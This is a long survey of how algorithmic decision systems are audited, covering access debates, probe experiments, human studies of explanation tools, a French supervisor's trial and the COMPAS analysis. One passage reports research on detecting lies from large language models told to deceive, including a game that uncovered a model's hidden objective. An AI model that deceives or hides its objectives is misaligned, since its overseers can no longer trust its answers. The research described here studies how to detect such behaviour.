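Cathy O'Neil, who runs the auditing firm ORCAA and blogs as mathbabe, answered each point in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She accepted three of the five as true but denied that they were flaws. She thinks an audit should determine whether a system treats some group badly, and whoever repairs the system should find the cause. In her view, an auditor also paid for repairs would have a reason to look for repairable problems. She does not care how a model reasons if it consistently passes a well-designed set of discrimination tests, and she considers explanations of algorithms "almost always nonsense".

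O'Neil also denied that she has to guess which inputs matter, saying that she uses all the historical data she can get on how a system treated real people. Those records go beyond black-box access and fit Casper and colleagues' own description of outside-the-box access, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. An auditor who could only query the benefits office's model would learn that it flags people who moved, but not that 30% of group A and 10% of group B had moved.

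The two sides also have different audits in mind. Casper and colleagues write largely about general-purpose AI, where an auditor may be looking for a rare and dangerous response that does not appear in past records. White-box access lets the auditor calculate which changes to an input would make such a response more likely. O'Neil asks whether a system has harmed a group of people, which a pattern across thousands of decisions can show.

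They do disagree about whether biased reasoning matters when the results look fair. If equal shares of both groups had moved last year, the benefits office would pass a comparison of flag rates, then fail it the next year if more people in group A moved. Repeated tests would detect the change only after it had happened, but an auditor who knew the rule could have predicted it. Both sides worry about false reassurance. Casper and colleagues warn that poor audits can increase trust without good grounds, and O'Neil discussed a similar risk in the podcast episode *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and O'Neil, 2026).

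Cen and Alur take the middle position that auditors need at least black-box access. Auditors can learn how a deployed model behaves by querying it, but not from its training data or training procedure alone, because either can produce many different models. *Auditing AI*, an earlier essay by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, made the stronger claim that black-box access is "more than enough" in many cases.

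Cen and Alur argue that how much more access an auditor needs depends on the claim and on who has to prove it. The operator benefits from releasing as little data as possible if the auditor presumes that the system complies until the evidence shows otherwise, but has a reason to supply data if the auditor presumes a violation. Cen and Alur agree with Casper and colleagues that queries may not show how to fix a problem. They also write that the results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the operator answers the queries honestly.

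### Varying access, data and computing together

Goyal, Cen and Ho's later *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tests what happens when the operator does not. The experiments replace the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to do one audit task. The researchers train the probe on many models for which they know the right answer, then score it on models it has not seen. They repeat this with different amounts of access, data and compute, and look for combinations that do equally well.

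The first resource is access. The audited models are neural networks, which calculate in stages called layers. Each hidden layer transforms the numbers from the previous stage, and the final stage produces a raw score that the model converts into a yes or no. At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only this decision. The next level adds the raw score, and each level after that adds one hidden layer, starting with the one nearest the output.

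Data means the number of queries. Computing capacity means the size of the probe, from 500 to 200,000 adjustable numbers.

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 models for the first task and 1,500 for the second, all on artificial data. Each model has five inputs, three hidden layers and only 865 parameters.

### Estimating a gap between groups

In the first task, the probe estimated the gap between two groups in how often a model gave a positive decision. To produce a wide range of gaps, the researchers rewarded some models during training for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it. The probe used between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group. The researchers then compared its estimate with the model's gap on 10,000 other cases. If the true gap is 0.20 and the probe estimates 0.26, the error is 0.06.

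More queries reduced the mean error by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the probe had at least about 10,000 parameters. Enlarging the probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

Access helps so little because the decisions already contain the answer. The gap is the difference between two averages of decisions, so the main uncertainty is whether the sampled cases are typical of their groups. If the model flags shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of the two groups, and the auditor samples $n_A$ and $n_B$ people from them, the standard error of the estimated gap is

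$$\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}}$$

For flag rates of 30% and 10%, as in the benefits office, the standard error of the difference is about 8 percentage points with 50 people from each group and 1.7 points with 1,000 from each. Access to the hidden layers does not make an unrepresentative sample representative, although it may help a little in predicting how the model would treat people outside the sample.

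The benefit of a larger probe probably does not carry over to real audits. The researchers tried four ways of presenting the queries to the probe, and none included the average decision for each group. The probe therefore had to learn a calculation that a human auditor can do by subtracting one average from another. Some of the smallest probes also had only one or two units per layer, too few to learn much from 100 queries.

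The access tested here was also narrower than white-box access usually is. The probe used the model's intermediate numbers for the queried cases, but not the model itself. An auditor with a copy of the model could run it on any number of cases, so for this task white-box access would be as useful as unlimited queries, provided that the auditor had enough realistic records.

### Detecting false answers

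In the second task, the operator cheats by secretly running the model on a different applicant from the one the auditor submitted. For example, the auditor submits an applicant whom the model would flag, and the operator reports the result for one it does not flag. The substitute is the case most similar to the submitted one among those that get the opposite decision with a raw score about as far from the threshold. The probe takes the submitted case and the reported response as input and predicts whether the response came from that case.

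The measure of success is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

When the probe had access only to decisions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than chance, regardless of how many queries or parameters it had. A yes or no carries no information about the case that produced it. If the operator falsely reports "not flagged" for an applicant, the same answer could be the true output of some other model. Detecting the lie would require information about how this particular model treats that applicant, which the operator is hiding and which training the probe on other models can't supply.

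Further access did help, as the table shows. The gains are averages over all amounts of data and all probe sizes.

| What the probe sees for each query | Gain in AUROC | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | | 0.50 |
| Also the raw score | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Also the last hidden layer | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Also the middle hidden layer | almost none | 0.64 |
| Also the first hidden layer | 0.05 | 0.69 |

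The first hidden layer is closest to the input, so it probably retains details of the applicant that later layers have lost. More queries improved detection up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped. Even with every layer visible, the probe averaged 0.69, so it picked the wrong response in nearly one pair out of three, though the best combinations of resources did better.

These figures depend heavily on how carefully the operator cheats. In one variation, the operator used the most similar case with the opposite decision and ignored the raw score. The scores of these cases clustered near the threshold, so a probe with access to raw scores detected the cheating almost perfectly.

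The operator in the experiment handed over the genuine hidden-layer numbers for the substituted case. A more determined operator could, for example, run a fairer model on the case that the auditor submitted. The numbers in every layer would then match the submitted case, and a probe that looks for mismatches would find none.

An auditor who sees only decisions can still detect a lie if they can compare those decisions with known ones, such as those in applicants' letters. The probe had no access to such records. A regulator who suspects cheating may therefore learn more from collecting 50 letters than from inspecting another hidden layer.

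The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, a model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it could otherwise answer correctly. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With the most data and full access, AUROC averaged 0.99 on this kind of lie but only 0.67 on unfamiliar kinds, such as denying knowledge to a user who states a harmful purpose. The probe for false answers may also do worse on unfamiliar lies, because the researchers trained and tested it on the same kind of substitution. In a 2025 auditing game that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with a language model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team with only query access did not.

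### Trading one resource for another

Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and operators could bargain over all three resources. If an operator refuses to reveal a model's internals, a regulator that only wants to measure a gap could accept more queries instead. For false answers, no number of queries made up for seeing only decisions. In lie detection, more examples largely made up for a simpler probe. On average, a probe with 3,000 examples and no hidden layers reached 0.90, compared with 0.92 for a probe with 100 examples and one hidden layer.

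Giving an auditor more queries instead of more access does not always protect an operator's secrets better. A few dozen exact scores can reveal a model that is a simple weighted sum, but measuring a gap between groups to within a few points takes hundreds or thousands of queries, so the operator would reveal such a model long before the auditor finished. Cen and colleagues propose limiting the number of queries for this reason. For a simple model, returning only decisions, or only each group's flag rate, would help more, although the auditor would then lose the raw scores that help to detect false answers.

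Auditors can also share one sample instead of drawing a fresh one for each audit. Couteau and colleagues propose that the parties select the sample publicly and that the operator evaluate it once. Each later auditor could verify the operator's statistics by rechecking a small part of the sample. This would suit a system that a regulator, an equality body and a court expert all want to examine. But the operator would know which cases are in the sample, so it could later change the model while keeping its decisions on those cases the same.

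### From five inputs to a national system

Goyal and colleagues say their curves do not represent every audit. A national credit or welfare system may use hundreds of inputs, and its data come from real people. Some of their findings should still apply to such a system, but others probably won't.

The finding about gaps between groups should also apply to systems with many inputs, because it rests mainly on arithmetic. The standard error depends on the flag rates and the number of people sampled, not on the number of inputs or the type of model. An auditor comparing flag rates therefore needs no larger sample for a system with 652 inputs than for one with five.

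Getting that sample is much harder in practice. The probe's queries came from the population whose gap it had to estimate, with half from each group and every group label correct. Real records rarely meet these conditions. If 1% of the people in a log of 5,000 decisions belong to a minority, the auditor has only 50 of them. A flag rate of 30% among those 50 has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

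Privacy measures can make an audit less accurate. *Access Denied* simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. It compared auditors who received only summary statistics with auditors who received individual records, with or without the model's outputs. Common ways of reducing or anonymising individual records greatly increased the error in estimated differences between groups. An operator could therefore appear cooperative by handing over thousands of records and still leave the auditor with an unreliable estimate.

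Goyal and colleagues also measured gaps in decisions but not in mistakes. Comparing mistakes requires outcome records, which an auditor cannot get by making more queries or inspecting more hidden layers.

The figures for detecting false answers are much less likely to carry over. Lenders and public bodies often use collections of decision trees, which have no hidden layers to reveal. Even for a neural network, it is unclear whether more inputs would make cheating easier or harder to detect. A record with more inputs gives a substitute more ways to differ from the submitted case, but a large population gives the operator more similar cases to choose from. The general point that a yes or no alone cannot prove where it came from applies to any model.

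A test on real data gives some support to black-box auditing. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight models, including neural networks and collections of decision trees, on records from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients. The models predicted death or disability from 25 inputs. The researchers then made 24 copies and planted one flaw in each, such as reversing the effect of a known risk factor or underestimating the risk for some patients. The second kind of flaw would lower a predicted risk of 50% to 27%.

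The auditor was a language model, GPT-6 Astra, which could run calculations and query the models but could not see their parameters or any files. It was not told that some models had planted flaws. It audited each flawed model three times and found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. A program written to look for these kinds of flaws found them in all 24 flawed models.

Liu and Yang also asked the auditor to write a surrogate for each model. On average, the surrogates reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs, which is hard to reconcile with O'Neil's view that explanations are nonsense. But the typical surrogate had 128 terms, too many for most people to take in. When the auditor repeated the task for two neural networks with access to their parameters, fidelity rose only from 94.7% to 95.1%.

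The auditor also raised many false or trivial alarms. A program could check 1,089 of the problems it reported, and 60% of those failed a test that the researchers had fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described real features of the models that were too small to pass, but 15% of the 1,089 described something the program could not find. An operator given such a list would need someone to check each item by querying the model again.

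These conditions suited a black-box auditor because the models returned their true outputs, the auditor could test many cases in a single call, and most of the planted flaws were large. A fault affecting one patient in 10,000 would be a harder test, and closer to the failures that worry Casper and colleagues.

Relationships that the auditor described accurately in the models also rarely held among patients. The auditor listed 601 unexpected relationships in the models without planted flaws, such as one between a combination of symptoms and the risk of death. Only 11% of them held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of relationships that the researchers had generated at random.

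## What auditors need to know to read explanations

Some researchers test how well people read explanations by planting a fault in a model and checking whether participants notice it. The researchers know the right answer, but most of the participants have not been auditors. Other researchers interview working auditors about what they do and what they lack. These interviews can't show whether the auditors read explanations correctly.

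### Data scientists and planted faults

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested people who build models for a living. They added common faults to US census data, then trained models on it to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average age, 38, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. This caused a spurious jump in the predictions at age 38.

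Eleven data scientists at a large technology company each received the data, a model, a tutorial and an explanation tool. Six had an interpretable model that adds up one curve per input, and five had SHAP charts explaining a collection of decision trees. The researchers asked questions that pointed towards six problems, such as "What is the relationship between age and income?", and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six. Four noticed the jump at age 38, and only one noticed that the data listed federal employees under three different names. Ten doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today, though the date alone was probably enough to raise that doubt.

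Participants nevertheless rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw that being 38 had the strongest positive influence on income, admitted not knowing why, and decided that it "makes sense". Another ran a separate statistical test on age, found that the result agreed with SHAP, and reported complete confidence. The agreement did not justify that confidence, because the test and the model used the same faulty data.

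With only 11 people, these rates are very uncertain; four out of 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 69%. Kaur and colleagues therefore surveyed 197 more people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the input names on the charts so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but were about as willing to deploy it as those who saw the genuine charts. Few people in either group expressed suspicion, and about two thirds of all participants considered the model ready for deployment. More experienced participants were less easily misled.

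People who used the interpretable model answered factual questions about the charts more accurately than SHAP users, and with less mental effort. They were also more sceptical of the model when the charts were scrambled. The two tools explained different models of similar accuracy, so the experiment compared each model together with its charts. The experiment gives some support to using interpretable models for auditing, but these models did not prevent overconfidence. The participant who accepted the jump at 38 was reading the interpretable model's curve.

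Two participants in the survey drew opposite conclusions about fairness from the same genuine SHAP charts. One thought that ethnicity and gender had little effect on the model. The other noticed that marital status was the strongest predictor, and asked whether a lender should approve married people and refuse single ones. Marital status can be a proxy for sex, but readers have to know this already because the charts don't indicate it.

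Giving readers more detail does not necessarily help. Kaur and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people found it easier to predict the output of models with few inputs, but seeing too much of a model's workings could overload them and make them more likely to follow its mistakes. Explanations can also deceive experts. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) found that misleading global explanations raised experts' trust in a biased model.

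### Faults that nobody suspects

The questions Kaur and colleagues asked contained hints about where to look, but auditors often have no such hints. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations reveal a fault that the reader does not already suspect. The faults were spurious signals, which predict the right answer in the training data but have no meaningful connection with it. In one real case, a model for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner that produced the image.

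The researchers planted such signals by adding a mark to every training image of one class, for example a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They called a model faulty if adding the mark to other images made it predict that class more than 85% of the time. In a sound model, this happened less than 10% of the time.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to judge models that identify dog breeds. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals, but not the other. Some participants saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. The table gives the median ratings.

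| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map of the pixels that mattered | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for the model's reliance on named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led participants to reject the faulty model. The explanations did lower its median rating from 4 to 3, so they may have made people more cautious, but 3 is only the middle of the scale. Even with a warning, only the concept scores led people to reject the model. Concept scores are of limited use to an auditor because someone must name the suspicious concept before the method can test for it.

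Adebayo and colleagues also compared the explanations by computer. Heat maps could highlight a visible tag, but only if the auditor chose an image that contained one. They often highlighted the tag in models without the fault too, so an auditor checking for that fault may raise a false alarm. Neither heat maps nor concept scores reliably revealed a blurred background. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown spurious signals. However, it compares explanation methods without human readers, so it does not show that a person would notice the difference.

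These results come from image models, and auditors may do better with a loan or benefits model because its inputs have names. A ranking of the benefits office's inputs would include "moved in the past year" even if no one had suspected it. The auditor would still have to recognise it as a possible problem, and many participants in Kaur and colleagues' study failed to recognise suspicious inputs.

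The language model in Liu and Yang's study found most planted flaws without being warned about them, but it could query the models. Participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study could only look at finished explanations. The studies differ in too many ways to compare directly, but an auditor who can follow up a strange chart with a test has an obvious advantage.

### The French supervisor's trial

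The French banking and insurance supervisor, the ACPR, ran a trial that was closer to a real audit. Four lenders (BPCE, Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, Société Générale and Younited Credit) volunteered to build models of consumer credit risk, and 12 teams of analysts tried to explain them, followed by students in a second session (ACPR, 2021).

*ACPR Tech Sprint on the explainability of artificial intelligence* (Dupont, 2022) describes the results of the sprint. The nine models had between 7 and 322 inputs, and the banks had trained them on real data. Teams had black-box access to the models and a set of realistic test records. They had two days, including a five-minute presentation to a jury from the ACPR and the French central bank.

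Most teams relied on general-purpose methods such as SHAP and surrogate models. They found it extremely hard to identify the type of model they were querying. The number of inputs affected the difficulty more than the type of model did, and a plain collection of decision trees could be as hard to explain as a more elaborate model.

One puzzle tested whether teams could detect a difference in training data. Two models were the same except that the data for one contained extra defaulted loans from customers with no earlier banking incidents, such as missed payments. An invented example shows what this does. Suppose that the original data contain 1,000 loans:

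| | Defaulted | Repaid | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier incident | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| No earlier incident | 40 | 810 | 5% |
| No earlier incident, after tripling the defaults | 120 | 810 | 13% |

An earlier incident raises the default rate by 35 percentage points in the original data but by only 27 points in the altered data. A model trained on the altered data will therefore tend to give incidents less weight. A team could have seen the lower weight in a ranking of inputs, but would have had to rule out a difference in the models' structure as the cause. No team solved the puzzle in the time available. An auditor with outside-the-box access could have solved it by counting the loans in each training set.

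Knowledge of lending helped teams interpret what they found. Some noticed that implausible records, such as a 50-year-old student, had a significant effect on predictions. Others found that predicted risk stopped rising for loans longer than ten years. They suspected that the bank had few such loans in its training data, but could not prove it. Ready-made software let teams analyse many models quickly. Teams that built their own tools could combine raw inputs into concepts a credit expert would recognise, but could not give all nine models equal attention.

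Dupont reports that the most complete and accurate explanations came from teams that combined data science, data engineering and visualisation skills. This is useful but weak evidence for mixed teams, because the jury marked presentation as well as technical achievement, the report gives no scores, and the ACPR did not assign skills to teams at random.

Few teams attempted a bonus question about whether the models were fair, so the trial provides little evidence on whether explanations help people find discrimination. The ACPR returned to the subject five years later in *L'équité algorithmique dans le secteur financier* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026), which discusses how financial firms can distinguish between people by risk, as their business requires, without creating unjustified inequalities.

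The supervisor may soon have to judge such questions itself. *Encadrement et surveillance de l’IA dans le secteur financier* (ACPR, 2026), presented to the industry on 1 July, assumes that the ACPR will become the AI Act's market surveillance authority for certain financial uses, although Parliament had not yet approved this. In *Mettre en œuvre une surveillance efficace de l’IA dans le secteur financier* (2025), Beau, a deputy governor of the French central bank and the ACPR's designated chair, writes that the ACPR must adapt its methods and strengthen its skills to supervise AI.

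### Matching the explanation to the reader

Before the trial, ACPR (2020) proposed four levels of explanation and suggested which readers need each one. The level describes the explanation rather than the model, so the same decision tree can have a level-1 explanation that lists its inputs and a level-4 explanation that sets out every branch.

| Level | Question | How to answer it | Example of a suitable reader |
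|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Observation | What does the algorithm do, and what is it for? | Observe its outputs or read an information sheet | Customer who receives an insurer's compensation offer |
| 2. Justification | Why did it produce this result? | Give simplified reasons, perhaps with a counterfactual | Customer who asks for an insurance quote; board that approves a model |
| 3. Approximation | How does it work? | Apply explanation methods and study its structure and data | Auditor |
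| 4. Replication | How can one prove that it works correctly? | Review every line of code, all the data and the parameters | Team that validates a bank's solvency model |

The ACPR's scheme sensibly separates what a customer needs from what an auditor needs, but level 3 seems too low for some audits. The ACPR expects auditors to check that a model contains no discriminatory bias. At level 3, they can rely on tools such as SHAP, which cannot prove that a model ignores an input. An auditor who needs such proof would want something closer to level 4. Even level 4 covers only the algorithm and its data, not what staff do with its output. The ACPR based its suggestions on an initial look at the market and put them out for consultation. It did not test whether readers at each level understood the explanations they received.

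### What working auditors say they lack

For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 people who carry out audits or build audit tools. The participants worked at 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, universities, charities, newsrooms and consultancies, and had backgrounds in engineering, law, journalism, advocacy, policy and research. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts and then through referrals, and all 27 interviews were with people in North America or Europe. The sample therefore shows that auditors have varied backgrounds, but it can't be used to estimate how common each background is.

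Ojewale and colleagues also catalogued 390 audit tools. Nearly half help to set or manage standards, for instance through statements of principle and checklists. About 30% analyse a model's performance, and these include tools for explanations and fairness tests. Only two help auditors to communicate their results, although Kaur and colleagues' findings suggest that readers of audit reports need a lot of help.

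Despite all these tools, difficulty getting data was one of auditors' most frequent complaints. An auditor at a civil society group said, "I wish I had something to force people to give me their data," and thought that companies mostly give access to people who will say nice things about the technology. Some auditors collect data themselves with web scrapers, but these need constant repair. One journalist had come to prefer working from outside the company, because access on a company's terms can show very little of what matters.

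Many complaints concerned expertise. Interviewees found general standards too vague to apply, and some found checklists too narrowly focused on fairness. A participant from a government agency described having to assemble open-source tools and said that "you need to have expertise to know what to look for." Several interviewees saw a gap between engineers and legal or compliance staff. For example, a legal team may ask whether a lender discriminates, and the engineers then have to guess which measure would answer the question.

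Auditors also lack a common method. In a survey of 152 audit practitioners by Costanza-Chock and colleagues (cited in Ojewale and colleagues), 62% used existing tools but only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit. Two auditors could therefore run the same software on the same model and reach different conclusions because they chose different comparisons.

### Supervisors and lawyers as readers

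Financial supervisors have different priorities from data scientists. *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021) drew on interviews with staff at three banks and two supervisory authorities. The supervisors considered explainability a matter of financial soundness and law as well as ethics. The banks still mainly used basic methods such as logistic regression, partly because they were unsure whether supervisors would allow anything more complex.

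*AI is Entering Regulated Territory* (Bertrand, Eagan and colleagues, 2024) reports on workshops with 13 supervisors and 6 banking professionals about models that detect money laundering. It identifies legal duties that conflict with the use of opaque models, and seven needs that supervisors have when a bank justifies its model. For supervisors, an explanation is evidence for the bank's justification, so it matters whether the explanation is reliable.

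*The explanation dialogues* (2025) used a questionnaire and follow-up interviews to ask legal experts whether each of several types of explanation was complete, understandable and compliant with the GDPR. It also examined whether the experts reasoned differently when the system's prediction was wrong. This design can show what lawyers expect of an explanation, but finding out whether they would spot one that misdescribes the model would require a test with planted errors, like those of Kaur and colleagues.

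### Standards for auditors' competence

AI auditing has begun to acquire rules about who may certify. ISO/IEC (2025) set requirements in standard 42006 for organisations that certify AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures by which a company or public body governs its AI. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) justifies specific competence criteria on the grounds that this market is new. EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from the Estonian standards body, lists ethics, data quality, risk and transparency as areas where AI poses unusual problems for certifiers.

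The ISO/IEC final draft has clauses on general and specific technical competence, on how auditors demonstrate their knowledge and experience, and on using outside technical experts. A certifier can therefore bring in a specialist when its own staff lack the knowledge.

Certifying a management system does not establish that a particular model makes good decisions. A bank could have sound procedures for testing its models and still deploy one that refuses too many creditworthy applicants from a minority. An auditor competent to check those procedures may not be able to tell whether a SHAP chart supports the bank's conclusion about that model.

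### The skills an audit team needs

The skills an audit team needs depend on the claim it wants to test. To establish whether a model uses an input, or how far changing the input moves the score, the team needs someone who understands machine learning well enough to choose an explanation method, know its assumptions and confirm surprising results with queries. An auditor unaware of the two conventions for Shapley values, for instance, could report that the benefits office's model uses group membership when it does not.

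Statistical skill matters most for claims about flag rates and errors. A statistician can calculate how many cases the team needs and how uncertain its estimate is. It is just as important that the statistician ask where the records came from and who is missing from them. The data scientist who tested age twice on the same faulty data did not ask this, despite knowing how to run a test.

A lawyer has to help decide, preferably before the tests start, whether a difference is unlawful. Whether a rule counts as direct or indirect discrimination affects what the operator may offer in its defence, and so what evidence the team should collect. The lawyer also needs enough technical knowledge to distinguish a local explanation from evidence about rates.

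Knowledge of the field helps the team judge whether a difference is justified and recognise proxies. A caseworker might know that people often move home after a separation, and question whether a recent move is a good reason to investigate someone. Someone with experience in lending would see at once that a 50-year-old student is an unusual applicant.

An audit team needs an engineer who can trace versions and logs to show that the system it examined is the one in use. The team may also need someone good at interviewing staff. Diakopoulos notes that audits of how an organisation governs its AI can use journalistic and even ethnographic methods to establish who knew what, and when.

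Few people have all these skills, and different professions lead audits: a law firm monitored Upstart's lending model, while accountancy firms audit many large online platforms. There is little evidence about which arrangement works best. Neither Kaur and colleagues nor Adebayo and colleagues tested professional auditors, and the ACPR's trial had no comparison group. The case for including a lawyer or a field expert rests mainly on the nature of the claims and on what auditors say in interviews, rather than on measured differences in what teams find. A supervisor could test whether such members help by planting the same faults in one decision system and having several teams that differ in a single skill audit it. Some teams should also have an AI agent that can query the model, because the human experiments of 2020 to 2022 predate such agents and may overstate how much technical skill the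 human members now need.

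## COMPAS, a score audited without the model

COMPAS is a set of scores that US courts and jails use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe (now equivant), considers the formula a trade secret, as the Wisconsin Supreme Court noted in *State v. Loomis* (2016), quoted in *Layered Opacity* (2022). The journalists and researchers who audited COMPAS had real defendants' scores and public criminal records but couldn't query the model, so they had less than black-box access.

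### Error rates from scores and outcomes

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its journalists used Florida's open-records law to get two years of scores from the sheriff's office in Broward County, where judges use the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Of the 18,610 people in the records, the journalists kept the 11,757 scored before trial. They matched names and dates of birth with court records to see who was arrested again within two years. When they checked 400 of these records, 3.75% contained a wrong match.

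Scores run from 1 to 10, and the company labels 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica counted both as higher risk. The table gives its results for Black and white defendants with two full years of records.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Higher risk, among those not rearrested | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
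| Low risk, among those rearrested | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Rearrested, among those rated higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica stressed the figures in the second and third rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk rating. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge of bias. It relied on "predictive parity", meaning that a higher-risk rating is correct equally often in both groups, which the last row roughly shows.

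Both sides had their arithmetic right. Let $p$ be the share of a group who are rearrested, $v$ the share of higher-risk ratings that prove correct, and $t$ the share of rearrested people whom the score had rated higher risk. Then the share of people not rearrested who nevertheless got a higher-risk rating is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot t$$

If $v$ and $t$ were both 60% in each group, the false-alarm rate would still be 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, because $p$ differs. An imperfect score can't equalise all of these rates when one group is rearrested more often. The formula doesn't explain why $p$ differs. The outcome records count arrests rather than crimes, so if police watch one group more closely, the records will overstate how much more often its members reoffend.

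The score contains information about rearrest. Corbett-Davies et al. (2016) reanalysed ProPublica's data and found that 81% of defendants with the highest score reoffended, compared with 22% of those with the lowest.

### A regression used as a surrogate

ProPublica also asked whether race affected the score once other factors were held fixed. The journalists fitted a logistic regression that used race, sex, age bracket, number of prior offences, type of charge and whether the person was later rearrested to predict whether a defendant would get a higher-risk rating. They concluded that Black defendants were 45% more likely than comparable white defendants to get one.

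Even if the regression is right, the headline figure doesn't apply to every defendant. According to the published coefficients, a white man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and is not rearrested has an 18% chance of a higher-risk rating. A Black man with the same record has a 26% chance, which is 45% higher and matches the headline figure. If both men have five prior offences, the chances are 45% for the white man and 57% for the Black man, an increase of only 26%.

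The regression works as a surrogate model because it imitates the outputs of a model that the journalists couldn't inspect. But its inputs differ from those of COMPAS. It includes race, while ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the original news story, acknowledged that none of the 137 questions behind the scores is about race. It also includes later arrests, which nobody could have known about when the county calculated the score, and leaves out most of the questionnaire, including questions about work and education.

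ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defended the regression as a test of whether race was related to the score after adjusting for other factors. The data support that modest claim, given the factors and age brackets ProPublica chose, but it is much harder to get from there to a claim about the formula. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder in a journal published by the US courts, called ProPublica's statistics faulty and concluded that they failed to show racial bias in COMPAS, but the critics still had no account of what the formula did instead.

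### Inferring the effect of age

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to recover part of the formula. They started from the company's guide for practitioners, which gives the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of five terms. Age and age at first arrest lower the score, and three subscales raise it: history of violence, education and work, and failure to comply with earlier sentences.

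The researchers had most of the criminal-history items but none of the 12 on education and work. An ordinary regression would therefore have been unreliable. For example, if younger defendants are more often unemployed, a regression without employment data would attribute some of unemployment's effect to age.

They looked instead at the lowest score at each age. The lowest-scoring 30-year-old should be someone with no criminal history before the current arrest and the least risky answer to every question, so only age should contribute to that person's score. If the guide's formula were accurate, the lowest scores would fall linearly with age.

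The minimum scores fell with age, but more slowly at older ages. For the general score, each extra year lowered the minimum by 0.056 raw points up to age 33, by 0.033 from then until about 50, and by 0.021 after that. (The company converts raw points to a scale of 1 to 10.) The minimum for the violent score was even less linear. Each year up to about 22 lowered it by 0.205 raw points, around eight times as much as each year after 48.

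The method assumes that at most ages the data include someone with the lowest possible risk. This is doubtful for the youngest defendants. If hardly any 19-year-olds in the data had finished school and held a steady job, their lowest scores would include points for education and work, and the curve would look too steep at that end. Rudin and colleagues reply that at many ages several people had exactly the same lowest score, which would be unlikely if they all had points from other sources. To check whether the curve appeared only because the data contain more young people, and so more extreme scores, they limited each age to 150 people. The curve barely changed.

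### How a wrong age curve creates a race effect

An invented score shows why the shape of the relationship between age and score matters. The score depends only on age: 8 points at age 20, 4 at 30 and 2 at 40. Everyone in group A is 20, while half of group B are 30 and half are 40. An auditor who knows each person's age, group and score, but not the formula, assumes that the score changes by the same amount with each year of age and fits a regression with terms for age and group.

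All the information about the slope comes from group B, where ten years lower the score by 2 points, or 0.2 a year. Extending that line back to age 20 gives 6, but people in group A score 8. The regression makes up the difference with a group effect:

$$\text{score} = 10 - 0.2 \times \text{age} + 2 \times (\text{1 if in group A, 0 if in group B})$$

This equation reproduces every score exactly, so as a surrogate it has an R-squared of 1. It still misrepresents the formula, which ignores group membership. One 20-year-old from group B would expose the mistake, because the equation predicts 6 and the real score is 8. In real data the groups' ages overlap, which usually makes the false effect smaller and can sometimes cancel it.

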